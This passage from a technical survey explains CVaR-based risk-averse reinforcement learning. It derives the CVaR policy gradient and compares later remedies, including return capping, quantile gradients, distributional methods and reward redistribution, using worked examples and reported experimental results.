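A policy-gradient method represents the policy as a function with adjustable parameters, usually the weights of a neural network. It runs the policy for a batch of whole trajectories, then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that improves the objective. Because it uses complete returns instead of the one-step recursions, it can take static CVaR as the objective without dividing it into steps. *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling* (Tamar, Glassner and Mannor, 2014) derived the gradient that most later work starts from.

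### Deriving the gradient

Let f(z) be the probability density of the return under the current policy, let v be the VaR at α, and write ∂ for the derivative with respect to one policy parameter. All the integrals below run over returns z ≤ v. The tail has probability α whatever the parameters are:

∫ f(z) dz = α.

When a parameter changes, the density changes and v moves, but the total stays at α. Differentiating both sides gives

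∫ ∂f(z) dz + f(v) × ∂v = 0.

CVaR is the average return in the tail, (1/α) × ∫ z f(z) dz, and its derivative also has one part for the density and one for the moving boundary:

∂CVaR = (1/α) × ( ∫ z ∂f(z) dz + v × f(v) × ∂v ).

The previous equation lets us replace f(v) × ∂v with −∫ ∂f(z) dz, which removes the boundary term:

∂CVaR = (1/α) × ∫ (z − v) ∂f(z) dz.

Finally, ∂f equals f × ∂log f, so the integral is an average over the tail:

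∂CVaR = E[ (G − v) × ∂log f(G) | G ≤ v ].

In most problems nobody can write down the density of the return. The probability of a trajectory is easier to handle, because it is a product of the starting-state probability, the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms depend on the parameters. Tamar and colleagues show that the same formula then holds with those terms alone:

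∂CVaR = E[ (G − v) × Σ ∂log π(aₜ|sₜ) | G ≤ v ],

where π(aₜ|sₜ) is the probability of the action taken at step t. The learner therefore doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

Subtracting v is essential. The ordinary policy gradient allows any constant to be subtracted from the return, because the sum of ∂log π averages to zero over all trajectories, but it does not average to zero over the worst tenth. Running an ordinary policy gradient on the worst tenth would therefore give the wrong direction, and Tamar and colleagues give an example in which the error is arbitrarily large. If all returns were positive, for example, the update would make the actions in the worst trajectories more likely. With v subtracted, the weight G − v is never positive in the tail, so the update lowers the probability of the actions in those trajectories, and lowers it most for the worst ones.

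### The algorithm

One update of the CVaR policy gradient goes as follows.

1. Run the current policy for N trajectories and record each return.
2. Sort the returns and take the one in position αN (rounded up) from the bottom as the estimate v̂ of the VaR.
3. For each trajectory with a return of v̂ or less, add up ∂log π over its actions and multiply the sum by G − v̂.
4. Add the results and divide by αN.
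5. Move the parameters a small step in that direction, discard the batch and start again.

With α = 0.1 and N = 20, only two trajectories pass step 3. One of them sets the threshold, so its weight is zero, and the whole update comes from the worst trajectory.

Suppose the delivery robot takes the short route, with its 5 percent chance of a crash, on all 20 trips in a batch. In 36 percent of such batches, no trip crashes, so every return is 10, v̂ is 10 and the gradient is zero. Another 26 percent have two or more crashes, so v̂ is −50 and all the weights are again zero. Only the 38 percent of batches with exactly one crash change the policy.

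Tamar and colleagues assume that returns are continuous, which rules out such ties. Under this and some smoothness assumptions, they prove that the estimate converges to the true gradient as N grows, and that the bias from estimating the threshold on the same small sample shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. If the batches slowly grow during training, the method converges to a local optimum. For discrete rewards they suggest adding a little smooth noise to the return, and they report that their own experiments with discrete rewards ran without trouble. In the robot's case, the noise would satisfy the theorem's assumptions but hardly help the learner, since two crashes would get weights near zero instead of exactly zero.

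The learner can also get stuck at a bad local optimum. If nearly all trips take the short route, the VaR is 10, so the long route's certain 6 counts as one of the worst outcomes. The average shortfall below 10 is 0.05 × 60 = 3 on the short route and 4 on the long one. Moving a few trips to the long route therefore lowers CVaR, from −20 when no trips take it to −20.5 when 5 percent do. CVaR begins to rise only when more than about 5.3 percent of trips take the long route, and it reaches 6 when they all do. A learner that starts below that point will settle on the short route even with the exact gradient and unlimited data.

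Tamar and colleagues tested the method on Tetris, awarding 1, 4, 8 and 16 points for clearing one, two, three and four lines at once. Waiting for a big clearance therefore earns more but lets the board fill up. With α = 0.05, the CVaR learner ended with a higher CVaR but a lower average score than an ordinary policy-gradient learner. The clearest difference in play was that the CVaR policy avoided making wells, which are deep gaps between filled columns. Filling a well can earn a lot of points, but wells raise the board.

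Learning was easier in this test because each update used 1,000 games, 50 of which fell in the tail, and because training began from a policy that had already learned to play a little. Most later experiments lack one or both of these advantages.

### Three reasons for slow learning

The most obvious problem is that only a fraction α of the trajectories contributes to the gradient, and the rest are discarded. In *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022) say α usually ranges from 0.01 to 0.05. They estimate that this reduces sample efficiency by a factor of 1/α compared with risk-neutral learning, or 20 to 100 times for that range.

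Another fault, which they call blindness to success, is that the update discards the best trajectories, including some that went well because the agent acted sensibly. In their Guarded Maze, the agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses a point per step, up to 32. The shortest path crosses a zone where, in 20 percent of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. This path has the best average return, but a longer path around the zone has the best CVaR. Early in training, the worst 5 percent of episodes are those where the agent meets the guard or fails to reach the target. An episode that happens to take the long path scores too well to fall in that 5 percent, so the agent never learns from it.

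The remaining fault is the vanishing gradient. If the worst returns are all identical and make up more than a fraction α of the total, every trajectory in the tail has a weight of zero, as in the batches with two crashes. Greenberg and colleagues found that as many as 90 percent of episodes in their maze reached neither the target nor the guard and so received the same low return. They prove that when a fraction β of outcomes shares the lowest return and β exceeds α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

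n × exp(−2N(β − α)²).

With α = 0.05, β = 0.25 and 400 trajectories per batch, the chance of escaping the stall is below one in ten million even after a million updates. Larger batches make escape even less likely, because it requires a batch in which bad outcomes are under-represented by chance.

A larger batch would fix the zero gradients on the short route, where crashes make up only 5 percent of outcomes, less than α. In the maze, the true gradient is zero until the policy changes, so a larger batch would not help.

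### Sampling harder conditions

Greenberg and colleagues combine two changes in their CeSoR algorithm. The first is to start training at α = 1, the ordinary average, and gradually lower α to its target. Early on, the learner uses all trajectories, including the successful ones, so it discovers how to reach the goal before it concentrates on failures.

The second change is a separate sampler that adjusts the conditions of the training environment, such as the probability that a guard is present, so that difficult episodes come up more often. It uses the cross-entropy method to repeatedly shift the sampling distribution towards episodes with low returns. To correct the gradient for this oversampling, the learner weights each trajectory by its probability under normal conditions divided by its probability under the harder ones.

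For the short route at α = 0.1, the ideal sampler would raise the crash probability from 0.05 to 0.5, as the adversary does in the reweighting form of CVaR. A batch of 20 trips would then contain ten crashes on average, and the chance of a batch with none would be about one in a million. Greenberg and colleagues prove that sampling directly from the tail reduces the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times what it was, if the error in the estimated threshold is negligible. This cancels the 1/α loss from discarded data. Tamar and colleagues had already found that this kind of weighted sampling made their Tetris learner converge more than twice as fast at α = 0.01.

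Greenberg and colleagues report that their method learned faster than the standard CVaR policy gradient on the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, and achieved a higher mean and CVaR. In the driving task, the standard method stayed too far behind the car ahead, while a risk-neutral learner had an accident.

The sampler requires control over the environment. This is possible in a simulator, and a company that collects driving data can choose the roads and hours. But Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* that in many problems nobody knows which conditions matter or can adjust them.

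Lowering α gradually needs no such control, but *Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the learner may get stuck at the risk-neutral policy. This can happen to the delivery robot. At α = 1 the learner moves towards the short route, which has the better average. If α reaches 0.1 while more than about 5.3 percent of trips still take the long route, the gradient reverses and leads to the safe policy. Once the share has fallen below that, lowering α to 0.1 is too late and the learner stays on the short route. The schedule has to be long enough for the robot to learn the task but short enough to keep it from settling on the risky route, and one can't know the right length in advance.

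### Mixing in a risk-neutral policy

Luo and colleagues start from the observation that caution often matters only in some states. A driver on an empty highway can do what a risk-neutral driver would do. They therefore write the policy as

π(a|s) = w(s) × π′(a|s) + (1 − w(s)) × πⁿ(a|s),

where πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is a learned weight between 0 and 1. In each state the agent follows π′ with probability w(s) and πⁿ otherwise.

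The CVaR policy gradient trains w and π′ on the worst trajectories of each batch. All trajectories also go into a store of past experience, so every one contributes to training. Implicit Q-learning, which learns from recorded data without trying out new actions, regularly updates πⁿ from this store. The risk-neutral part also reaches the goal early in training, which makes the tail of the return distribution less flat.

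In a small maze with one risky square, Luo and colleagues gave the agent the best risk-neutral policy before training. After training, w was high only near the start, where the safe and short paths split. Elsewhere the agent could follow the risk-neutral policy. But in harder tasks, using a pretrained risk-neutral network often led to a worse result, so they learn the risk-neutral policy πⁿ together with the rest.

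The method loses its advantage when the risk-neutral policy chooses bad actions in the states that matter. Mead and colleagues tried it on a version of LunarLander, a simulated landing task, in which the risk-neutral policy goes right and the risk-averse one goes left. The mixture converged to the risk-neutral policy.

Luo and colleagues also claimed success where the plain CVaR gradient failed, on some tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Part of that evidence now looks weaker. A later comparison by Luo and Erick Delage left out two of the tasks because the simulated animals could earn high returns by wandering near the starting point. A policy that does this may avoid the risky region without having learned anything about risk.

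### Weighting rewards by the chance of a bad ending

Another approach modifies the reward at every step of every trajectory so that an ordinary risk-neutral learner optimises CVaR. Kim and Min proposed one version, predictive CVaR policy gradient, in 2024. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes how it trains a predictor f(s, k) of the probability that a trajectory will end in the worst fraction α, given the current state s and the reward k collected so far, and then multiplies each reward by that probability.

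The standard method waits until a trajectory ends, then counts it fully or not at all. With the predictor, a trajectory with a 30 percent chance of ending in the tail contributes 30 percent of its next reward, so good trajectories also influence the policy. The approach depends on how well the predictor learns the probability of a rare event while that probability changes with the policy. This was a serious weakness in Luo and Delage's tests.

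### Capping the return

Mead and colleagues keep all trajectories but cap each return G at C, so the objective becomes the average of min(G, C). They prove that if C is the VaR of the policy with the best CVaR, every policy that maximises this average also maximises CVaR.

The result also follows from Rockafellar and Uryasev's target formula. The shortfall below a target y equals y − min(G, y), so for a fixed y, minimising the expected shortfall is the same as maximising the average of the capped return min(G, y). The cap y is the same as Bäuerle and Ott's target, and Mead and colleagues likewise add the reward collected so far to the state.

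To let the learner assign credit to individual steps, they convert the capped return into a per-step reward. If Rₜ is the total reward up to and including step t, the adjusted reward is

r̂ₜ = min(Rₜ, C) − min(Rₜ₋₁, C).

Suppose the cap is 10 and the rewards are 6, 7 and −5. The running totals are 6, 13 and 8, which the cap turns into 6, 10 and 8. The adjusted rewards are the changes between these capped totals, 6, 4 and −2, and they add up to the capped return of 8. The last adjusted reward is −2 rather than −5 because the first three points lost came out of the surplus above 10. Luo and Delage note that the adjusted rewards sum to exactly the capped return only without discounting, although Mead and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.99 for their experiments.

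The right cap is unknown at the start, so Mead and colleagues estimate the VaR v̂ of the current policy from each batch and move the cap part of the way towards it, from C to C + η(v̂ − C), where η is a step size. They also set a minimum for the cap to keep it away from the flat tail. The CVaR of any policy is a safe minimum, because it can't exceed the VaR of the best policy. They often set the minimum slightly above the score of an agent that does nothing, but this small increase means the minimum is no longer guaranteed to be safe.

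The two routes show what the cap achieves and how it can go wrong.

| Trips on the long route | CVaR, α = 0.1 | Average return capped at 6 | Average return capped at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | 3.2 | 7 |
| 5% | −20.5 | 3.34 | 6.95 |
| 10% | −19.2 | 3.48 | 6.9 |
| 50% | −8 | 4.6 | 6.5 |
| 100% | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The best policy always takes the long route, so the correct cap is 6. With that cap the objective rises steadily from top to bottom, so the local optimum at the short route disappears. But a learner that already takes the short route has a VaR of 10. If the cap is set to that estimate, the objective becomes the plain average, and the learner keeps taking the short route. Any cap below about 8.9 would have worked here.

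Mead and colleagues tested the method in five tasks against the plain CVaR policy gradient and CVaR-PPO, a stronger variant of their own. CVaR-PPO applies proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to the worst fraction α of trajectories. PPO is a widely used policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy.

In a betting game, the agent starts with 16 tokens and makes six bets, each with a 0.8 probability of winning. Betting everything every time gives the best average result, but it leaves the agent with no tokens in 74 percent of games. At α = 0.2, the plain CVaR gradient learned to bet nothing. Return capping found a policy with a clearly better CVaR, which CVaR-PPO did not match.

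In a road-navigation task at α = 0.05, CVaR-PPO did about as well as return capping in most runs, but in two of its eight runs it never learned to reach the destination. Mead and colleagues left those two runs out of the main plot and showed them in an appendix.

The methods differed most clearly in the continuous version of the Guarded Maze, also at α = 0.05. All six runs of return capping found the safe path. Of the six CVaR-PPO runs, two found the safe path, one took the risky path and three never reached the goal. No run of the plain CVaR gradient reached the goal. In a maze made of discrete squares, at α = 0.2, CVaR-PPO reliably found the safe path but needed about twice as many steps as return capping.

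In both mazes, the path learned depended on the minimum cap. Setting it to the VaR of the best policy, the theoretically recommended value, led to the risky path, while a lower cap led to the safe one. Mead and colleagues suggest that a high cap reinforces the first short path the learner finds, while a low one keeps it from favouring short paths for long enough to discover the detour.

In LunarLander the low minimum did not work consistently. With the minimum set instead to the CVaR of a trained risk-neutral policy, the agent learned to land on the safe side, but training that policy took 400,000 extra simulation steps. CVaR-PPO also landed there but remained overcautious, and the plain CVaR gradient found no successful policy.

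### Adding quantile gradients

Luo and Delage make use of the fact that VaR has a correct one-step recursion. The CVaR of a policy is the average of its VaRs at all levels β from 0 to α, so they write the objective as

(1 − ω) × CVaR at α + ω × average of VaR at β, for β between 0 and α.

Both terms have the same value, so the weight ω affects only how the learner estimates the direction of improvement, not what it maximises. The CVaR term still uses the worst trajectories, while the VaR term can use every step of every trajectory.

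For each trajectory, the method draws a level β at random between 0 and α and takes the estimated β-quantile of the return in the starting state as a target. After each reward, it updates the level in the same way as the VaR method of Hau and colleagues. Their method uses the level to choose actions, but this one uses it only to evaluate them, so the policy depends only on the state.

The method scores an action positively if the chance of its return falling below the current quantile estimate is less than β, and negatively if the chance is greater. It combines the gradient from these scores with the ordinary CVaR gradient. A separate network learns the quantiles from all the data.

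The objective is unchanged, so its local optima remain. For example, if the robot nearly always uses the short route and β is 0.08, the quantile estimate is 10. The added term scores the short route well because its return is below 10 with probability only 0.05, and scores the long route badly because its return is always below 10. The term therefore also pushes the robot towards the short route. It should help most when the learner lacks data or has a flat tail, and least when the CVaR gradient itself points the wrong way.

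In the experiments, the network tracks ten quantile levels (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95). With α = 0.1, any draw between 0 and 0.1 has 0.05 as its nearest level, so the average over the tail is just the VaR at 0.05. Only the CVaR term then accounts for outcomes worse than that value.

Luo and Delage prove that the best policy of this kind maximises the new term when the quantile estimates are its own. A learner starts with neither that policy nor its quantiles, and they don't know whether repeated updates from an arbitrary starting point converge to the best policy. To deal with this, they reduce ω to zero during training, so that the final phase is a plain CVaR policy gradient with its usual guarantee of a local optimum. They did this in two of their three tasks but kept ω at 0.5 in the third, the maze.

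### The 2026 comparison

Luo and Delage compared their method with the plain CVaR policy gradient and three of the remedies, using ten random seeds per method and 20 trajectories per update. They left out CeSoR because it needs control of the environment.

The maze gives a reward of −1 per step and 10 for reaching the goal. One square on the shortest path gives a random reward with the same mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 30. In LunarLander, landing on the right half of the ground adds a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 100, so a risk-averse agent should land on the left. InvertedPendulum gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent keeps a pole upright on a cart. When the cart is to the right of a certain point, the reward for each step also includes noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 10.

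| Method | Maze, α = 0.1 | LunarLander, α = 0.2 | InvertedPendulum, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CVaR gradient | Learned no reasonable policy | Slower than return capping | Slow, but avoided the noisy side |
| Predicted tail membership | Earned some reward, then failed | Learned no reasonable policy | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Mixture with a risk-neutral policy | Not tested | Slightly better than the plain gradient | Faster than the plain gradient, slower than the others |
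| Return capping | High return, but not always the safe path | High return, but did not land on the left reliably enough | High return, but did not reliably avoid the noise |
| Added quantile gradients | Found the safe path quickly in a stable way | Landed on the left almost always; highest CVaR | High return and avoided the noise |

Luo and Delage attribute the plain gradient's failure in the maze to the flat tail. The small batch probably made the failure worse, because at α = 0.1 each update had at most one distinct trajectory with a non-zero weight, barring ties. Luo and Delage suspect that the method that predicts tail membership failed because its network could not learn reliably from the cumulative reward. They left the mixture out of the maze experiment because it already contains the best risk-neutral policy there. In InvertedPendulum, they found the mixture sensitive to its settings.

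Return capping found the safe path in every run of its own continuous maze, but only sometimes in the other setup. Several differences between the setups may explain this.

The cap is the most likely one. Luo and Delage fixed it at the VaR of the best policy, which they estimated as 0 in the maze. That is the theoretically correct value, but the same kind of setting led Mead and colleagues' own maze agents to the risky path. In LunarLander, Luo and Delage fixed the cap at 270, as Mead and colleagues had suggested, and in InvertedPendulum they chose 230 from four candidates.

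The learning algorithms also differed. Mead and colleagues used PPO, which makes many small updates from each batch, and in the mazes they went through each batch six times. Luo and Delage used plain policy gradients for everything except the risk-neutral part of the mixture, so that differences in data reuse would not affect the ranking. Their maze networks also received only the agent's coordinates, so they couldn't accurately predict the capped reward, which depends on what the agent has collected so far.

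The tasks also differed. In the discrete maze of Mead and colleagues, the risky path takes 6 steps and the safe one 14. A cap of 0 in the 2026 maze implies a safe path of about 10 steps, which makes the detour easier to find. In LunarLander, Mead and colleagues added 70 points as well as noise to the reward for landing on the right, so landing on the safe left side gave a lower average return. Without the 70 points, the two sides are equally good on average. The 2026 versions of LunarLander and InvertedPendulum therefore test whether a learner avoids noise when doing so doesn't lower its average return, which is an easier test than whether it will give up some average return for safety.

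In both papers, the new method performs best on tasks adapted for that paper. The 2026 comparison also omits CVaR-PPO, the strongest baseline in the earlier paper. It provides good evidence that quantile gradients help when batches are small, but it doesn't show that they would beat return capping that uses PPO and an adaptive cap, on a task where safer behaviour lowers the average return.

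## Can learning the whole distribution of returns do better?

The CVaR policy gradient learns slowly because its updates come from only the worst trajectories in each batch. Distributional reinforcement learning uses every step of every trajectory. It estimates the whole distribution of the return that follows each action in each state, and the agent can calculate the CVaR of any action from that estimate.

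### Learning a distribution by its quantiles

A common version, which Will Dabney and colleagues published in 2018, describes each distribution by N numbers, q₁ to q_N. Each qᵢ estimates the quantile at level τᵢ = (i − 0.5)/N. With N = 10, the levels are 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95.

The learner fits these numbers by quantile regression. If a sampled return z differs from the estimate q by u = z − q, the loss is

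τ × u if u is positive, and (1 − τ) × (−u) if u is negative.

At τ = 0.05, the loss for an estimate above a sampled return is 19 times the loss for an estimate the same distance below it. The average loss is lowest when the estimate is the 0.05-quantile, the value that 5 percent of returns fall below.

The learner can update its estimates before the trajectory ends. After a reward r and a move to state s′, it picks a next action a′ and treats the N values r + γqⱼ(s′, a′) as equally likely samples of the return. For each sample, it raises qᵢ by τᵢ times the learning rate if the sample lies above qᵢ, and lowers it by 1 − τᵢ times the learning rate if the sample lies below. *Risk-sensitive actor-critic with static spectral risk measures* (Moghimi and Ku, 2026) uses the Huber form of this loss, which replaces |u| with ½u² for small errors u, so that the corrections shrink as the estimate gets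 close.

Suppose the ten estimates for some action are

−12, −3, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 11.

Their average, 3, is the estimated mean return. The estimated CVaR is the average of the lowest αN of them, so it is −12 at α = 0.1, −7.5 at α = 0.2 and about −4.7 at α = 0.3. With a learning rate of 1, a sample of 0 would raise the lowest estimate by 0.05 and the next by 0.15, and lower the third by 0.75. A sample of either −40 or −4,000 would lower the lowest estimate by 0.95. A single disaster therefore can't distort the estimates much, but they are also slow to reflect how bad it was.

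Ten quantiles describe the tail only coarsely. If the delivery robot's short route crashed on 4 percent of trips instead of 5, its 0.05-quantile would be 10, so the estimated CVaR at α = 0.1 would also be 10, while the true value would be −14. If it crashed on 6 percent, the estimate would be −50 and the true value −26. In general, a disaster with probability below 1/(2N) does not affect any of the N quantiles.

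Luo identifies another weakness, quantile crossing, in which a network's estimate for a low quantile level is above its estimate for a higher one. The average of the "lowest" quantiles then depends on whether one picks them by level or by estimated value. Luo prevents this by learning a smooth curve that can only rise with the level.

### Choosing the best CVaR in every state

Once the agent has a CVaR estimate for each action, it can take the action with the highest CVaR in every state. Dabney and colleagues proposed this greedy rule, and many later algorithms use it. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* (Lim and Malik, 2022) proved that the rule can fail to maximise static CVaR and can also fail to maximise nested CVaR, with one counterexample for each.

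Let α be 0.2. With probability 0.7, the agent receives 10 and the run ends. Otherwise it receives nothing and chooses between a sure 1 and a gamble that pays 10 with probability 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.3. In that state the gamble has a CVaR of 0, so the greedy agent takes the sure 1, and the CVaR of its whole return is 1. If it took the gamble, it would end with 0 only 9 percent of the time, and the CVaR of its whole return would be (0.09 × 0 + 0.11 × 10)/0.2 = 5.5.

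Suppose the agent has to choose at the start between a sure 1 and the same two chances at 10, with nothing to decide in between. The greedy agent computes a CVaR of 5.5 for the two chances and takes them. Under nested CVaR, the second chance is worth 0. The first chance then has a 0.3 probability of leading to a state worth 0, so the whole option is also worth 0 and the sure 1 is the better choice.

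The greedy rule thus maximises nested CVaR in one problem and static CVaR in the other. It measures all of the remaining return at once, as static CVaR does, but resets to level α in every state, as nested CVaR does. The resulting policy has no known objective. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?*, prove that existing distributional methods cannot guarantee an optimal policy, or even that an update improves the risk measure.

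### Adjusting the threshold along the way

Lim and Malik keep the learned distributions but change how the agent chooses actions from them. At the start, the agent picks the action with the highest CVaR and sets a threshold b equal to that action's VaR. After each reward r, it replaces b with (b − r)/γ, as in Bäuerle and Ott's augmented state. From then on, it picks the action with the smallest expected shortfall E[(b − G)₊]. With ten quantiles qᵢ, this is the average of max(b − qᵢ, 0).

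In the example with the late choice, the threshold starts at 10 and stays at 10 after a reward of 0. The expected shortfall is 9 for the certain reward of 1 and 0.3 × 10 = 3 for the gamble, so the agent gambles and achieves the CVaR of 5.5.

Bäuerle and Ott's method stores a value for every combination of state, action and threshold. A learner that uses the whole distribution of returns stores one distribution for each state and action, so it doesn't have to experience the same transition again under many thresholds. But the distribution of future returns depends on the agent's later actions, which may depend on the threshold, so one distribution is not always enough.

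Lim and Malik's guarantee is limited to cases where the best CVaR policy is unique and depends only on the ordinary state. If the learner already has that policy's return distributions, their rule follows the policy exactly. Under a further condition, their learning update also leaves these distributions unchanged. Whether learning reaches them from an arbitrary start is an open question. Learning did reach them on small problems with known answers, and it also found some history-dependent policies, which the theory doesn't cover.

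### Predicting the chance of ending in the tail

Other recent methods go back to the augmented state and try to make it easier to learn. In Bäuerle and Ott's equation, the agent receives no signal until the trajectory ends, when it learns its shortfall. For most trajectories the shortfall is zero. Kim and Min (2026), in *Predictive CVaR Q-Learning*, spread this signal over the steps by learning two functions of the state, the amount b still needed and the action:

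- g(s, b, a) is the probability that the remaining return is b or less.
- f(s, b, a) is the average remaining return, counting it as zero whenever it exceeds b.

The expected shortfall is g × b − f, and the agent takes the action that makes it smallest. Without discounting, both functions have one-step equations:

g(s, b, a) = E[g(s′, b − r, a′)]

f(s, b, a) = E[f(s′, b − r, a′) + r × g(s′, b − r, a′)].

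As in Kim and Min's earlier policy gradient, the learner weights each reward by the chance of a bad ending. Since g gives the probability of every possible shortfall, it again learns a whole distribution, which now takes the target into account.

The coin example from the discussion of augmented states shows how the equations work. With a target of 10, the agent gambles after a 0, where g = 1 and f = 5. After a 10 it has reached the target, and if it takes the sure 4, g and f are both 0. At the start, g is therefore the average of 1 and 0, which is 0.5, and f is the average of 5 + 0 × 1 and 0 + 10 × 0, which is 2.5. The expected shortfall is 0.5 × 10 − 2.5 = 2.5, as before.

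Kim and Min also randomise the agent's starting target during training to keep it from seeing only failures. Some trajectories then follow a bold policy and others a cautious one. Each stored transition updates the two functions for every target in a grid.

They prove that choosing actions greedily with respect to a policy's exact f and g never lowers the best CVaR obtainable by tuning the target. The proof is for finite horizons, doesn't cover errors in the learned functions, and assumes that no single value of the remaining return has positive probability. The coin example violates the last assumption, but the equations still work there.

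Both tests use α = 0.1 and tables instead of neural networks. One is a small decision tree with two choices between a safe and a risky action. The risk-neutral policy has a CVaR of 1.96, the best possible is 2.50, and the new method reached 2.45. A Q-learning baseline that used only the final shortfall was erratic and settled on a worse policy.

The other test uses an 8-by-10 grid where 30 percent of moves go in an unintended direction. Reaching the goal gives a reward of about 50, and hitting an obstacle gives a penalty of about 50. The new method achieved a CVaR of −55.84, compared with −58.37 for the risk-neutral policy and −53.34 for the best policy. That is only about half of the possible improvement, though Kim and Min call it close to optimal. They also had to start training from a risk-neutral policy. Otherwise, the agent failed to find the safe route even with randomised targets,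 so the method reduces blindness to success but doesn't eliminate it.

### Rewarding progress towards the target

Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, get a signal at every step with a single function. Their state also includes the amount b still needed, which they write with the opposite sign. The new reward for each step is the amount by which the original reward r reduces the gap to the target:

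r̃ = b₊ − (b − r)₊.

Without discounting, this is the adjusted reward of return capping. Here, b is also divided by γ after each step, which makes the sum exact with discounting too. For example, with a target of 10, γ = 0.9 and rewards of 6, 7 and −5, the adjusted rewards are 6, 4.44 and −2.16. Their discounted sum is 8.25, the same as the discounted return. If the return had exceeded 10, the sum would have been 10.

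The change also fixes a fault in the original equation for tasks that never end. That equation contains no rewards, so a learner that starts with a table of zeros will compute zeros forever. Bäuerle and Ott's proof avoids this by allowing only certain unbounded starting functions, a restriction that is hard to enforce in a learning algorithm. Muni and colleagues prove that, with the new reward, repeated updates from any bounded starting table converge to the correct function.

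They also prove that b can stay within a fixed interval and bound the error from dividing that interval into a grid. With a spacing of Δ, and rewards shifted so that none is positive, the loss in CVaR is at most

γΔ / ((1 − γ)α).

For γ = 0.95 and a spacing of 0.01, the bound is 1.9 at α = 0.1 and 19 at α = 0.01. This is a worst case, but the bound grows as α shrinks, so a rarer tail may need a finer grid.

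When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, it can use Q-learning. After each step, it updates the estimates for every b on the grid, because it can calculate how the observed reward would have changed each b. The estimates converge if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate falls at a suitable pace. As with Bäuerle and Ott's function, the same table works for every α.

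The only test is a small grid world in which a robot loses 1 point per step and 10 for entering a crater. Muni and colleagues used 5,000 values of b and ten random seeds. As α fell, the robot entered fewer craters and increasingly chose a longer route, and at small α its policy had a higher CVaR than the risk-neutral one. Q-learning's results matched the solution computed from the known transition probabilities, except for some instability at α between 0.5 and 0.6, where the best route changes. Muni and colleagues leave neural networks to future work, so nobody yet knows whether the guarantee leads to faster learning on large problems.

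### Spectral measures

In *Beyond CVaR* (2025), Moghimi and Ku developed a value-based method for static spectral measures, which are weighted averages of all the quantiles. They extended it to continuous actions and fixed datasets in 2026. Both versions replace the single target with a concave function h of the total return and maximise E[h(G)]. The slope of h at each return is the weight that the measure gives to that return's quantile. For a mean-CVaR objective with equal weights and α = 0.1, the slope is 5.5 below the VaR and 0.5 above it.

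The learner alternates between computing h from the estimated distribution of returns at the starting state and improving the policy with h fixed. The extra state consists of the discounted reward collected so far and the current discount factor, which let the agent convert any future return into a total return.

Moghimi and Ku prove for finite problems that the policy step converges to the best policy for a fixed h. They also prove that the alternation never lowers the objective and approaches a point where its gradient is zero, but this does not guarantee the best policy overall. The delivery robot can still get stuck on the short route, as with return capping, because the target is again that route's own VaR of 10. The methods of Kim and Min and of Muni and colleagues can avoid this because they learn values for a grid of targets and search the whole grid.

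In exchange, the spectral method has results on larger problems. Moghimi and Ku added it to TD3, a standard algorithm that trains one network to choose continuous actions and others to evaluate them. They compared it with DSAC, a distributional algorithm that reapplies the risk measure in every state. They used a simulator of HIV treatment (α = 0.1, with a weight of 0.4 on the mean) and three simulated walking or running robots with random penalties (α = 0.2, with a weight of 0.2 on the mean). Each cell gives the mean and then the CVaR, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100.

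| Task | TD3, static mean-CVaR | TD3, risk-neutral | DSAC, measure in every state | DSAC, risk-neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV treatment | 100 / 54 | 72 / 45 | 88 / 31 | 81 / 28 |
| HalfCheetah | 98 / 93 | 82 / 76 | 79 / 70 | 81 / 68 |
| Hopper | 101 / 99 | 100 / 95 | 54 / 47 | 62 / 53 |
| Walker2D | 97 / 94 | 82 / 67 | 80 / 27 | 76 / 31 |

The static objective raised TD3's CVaR in all four tasks, most clearly in HalfCheetah and Walker2D. Applying the risk measure in every state made little difference to DSAC, and the changes in Hopper and Walker2D are small compared with the spread over the five seeds. Risk aversion cannot explain the higher averages in the first column, because no policy can have a better average than the best risk-neutral one, which the risk-neutral learners had evidently not found.

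Since TD3 and DSAC differ in other ways, comparing two versions of TD3 gives better evidence about the greedy rule. In a simulated trading task, Moghimi and Ku trained TD3 with the same spectral measure, applied either to the whole return or separately in each state. When risk aversion was higher, the version that applied it in each state earned a lower average return.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

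In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from a dataset of past behaviour and cannot try anything new. This suits tasks where it is dangerous to collect examples of failure, but it makes the tail the least reliable part of the learned distribution.

Suppose a dataset contains 20 trips on each of ten routes, and the true crash rate on every route is 5 percent. A given route has no recorded crash with probability 0.36, so the chance that at least one of the ten has none is about 99 percent. A learner that picks the route with the best estimated CVaR will choose one with no recorded crashes. A robot learning online would soon crash there and correct its estimate, but one learning offline cannot collect new trips, so its estimate stays wrong.

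Actions missing from the data are an even bigger problem. The update for one state uses the estimated quantiles of an action in the next state, and if that action was never taken there, the network has to extrapolate those quantiles. The errors spread back to earlier states, and the agent tends to choose actions whose returns are overestimated.

Offline methods therefore add pessimism about unfamiliar actions. ORAAC, which Núria Armengol Urpí, Sebastian Curi and Andreas Krause introduced in 2021, limits the agent to actions similar to those in the dataset. CODAC, from the same year, builds on conservative Q-learning (CQL), which counteracts overestimated values for actions with little support in the data. Both apply the risk measure afresh in every state, so they have the inconsistency that Lim and Malik found.

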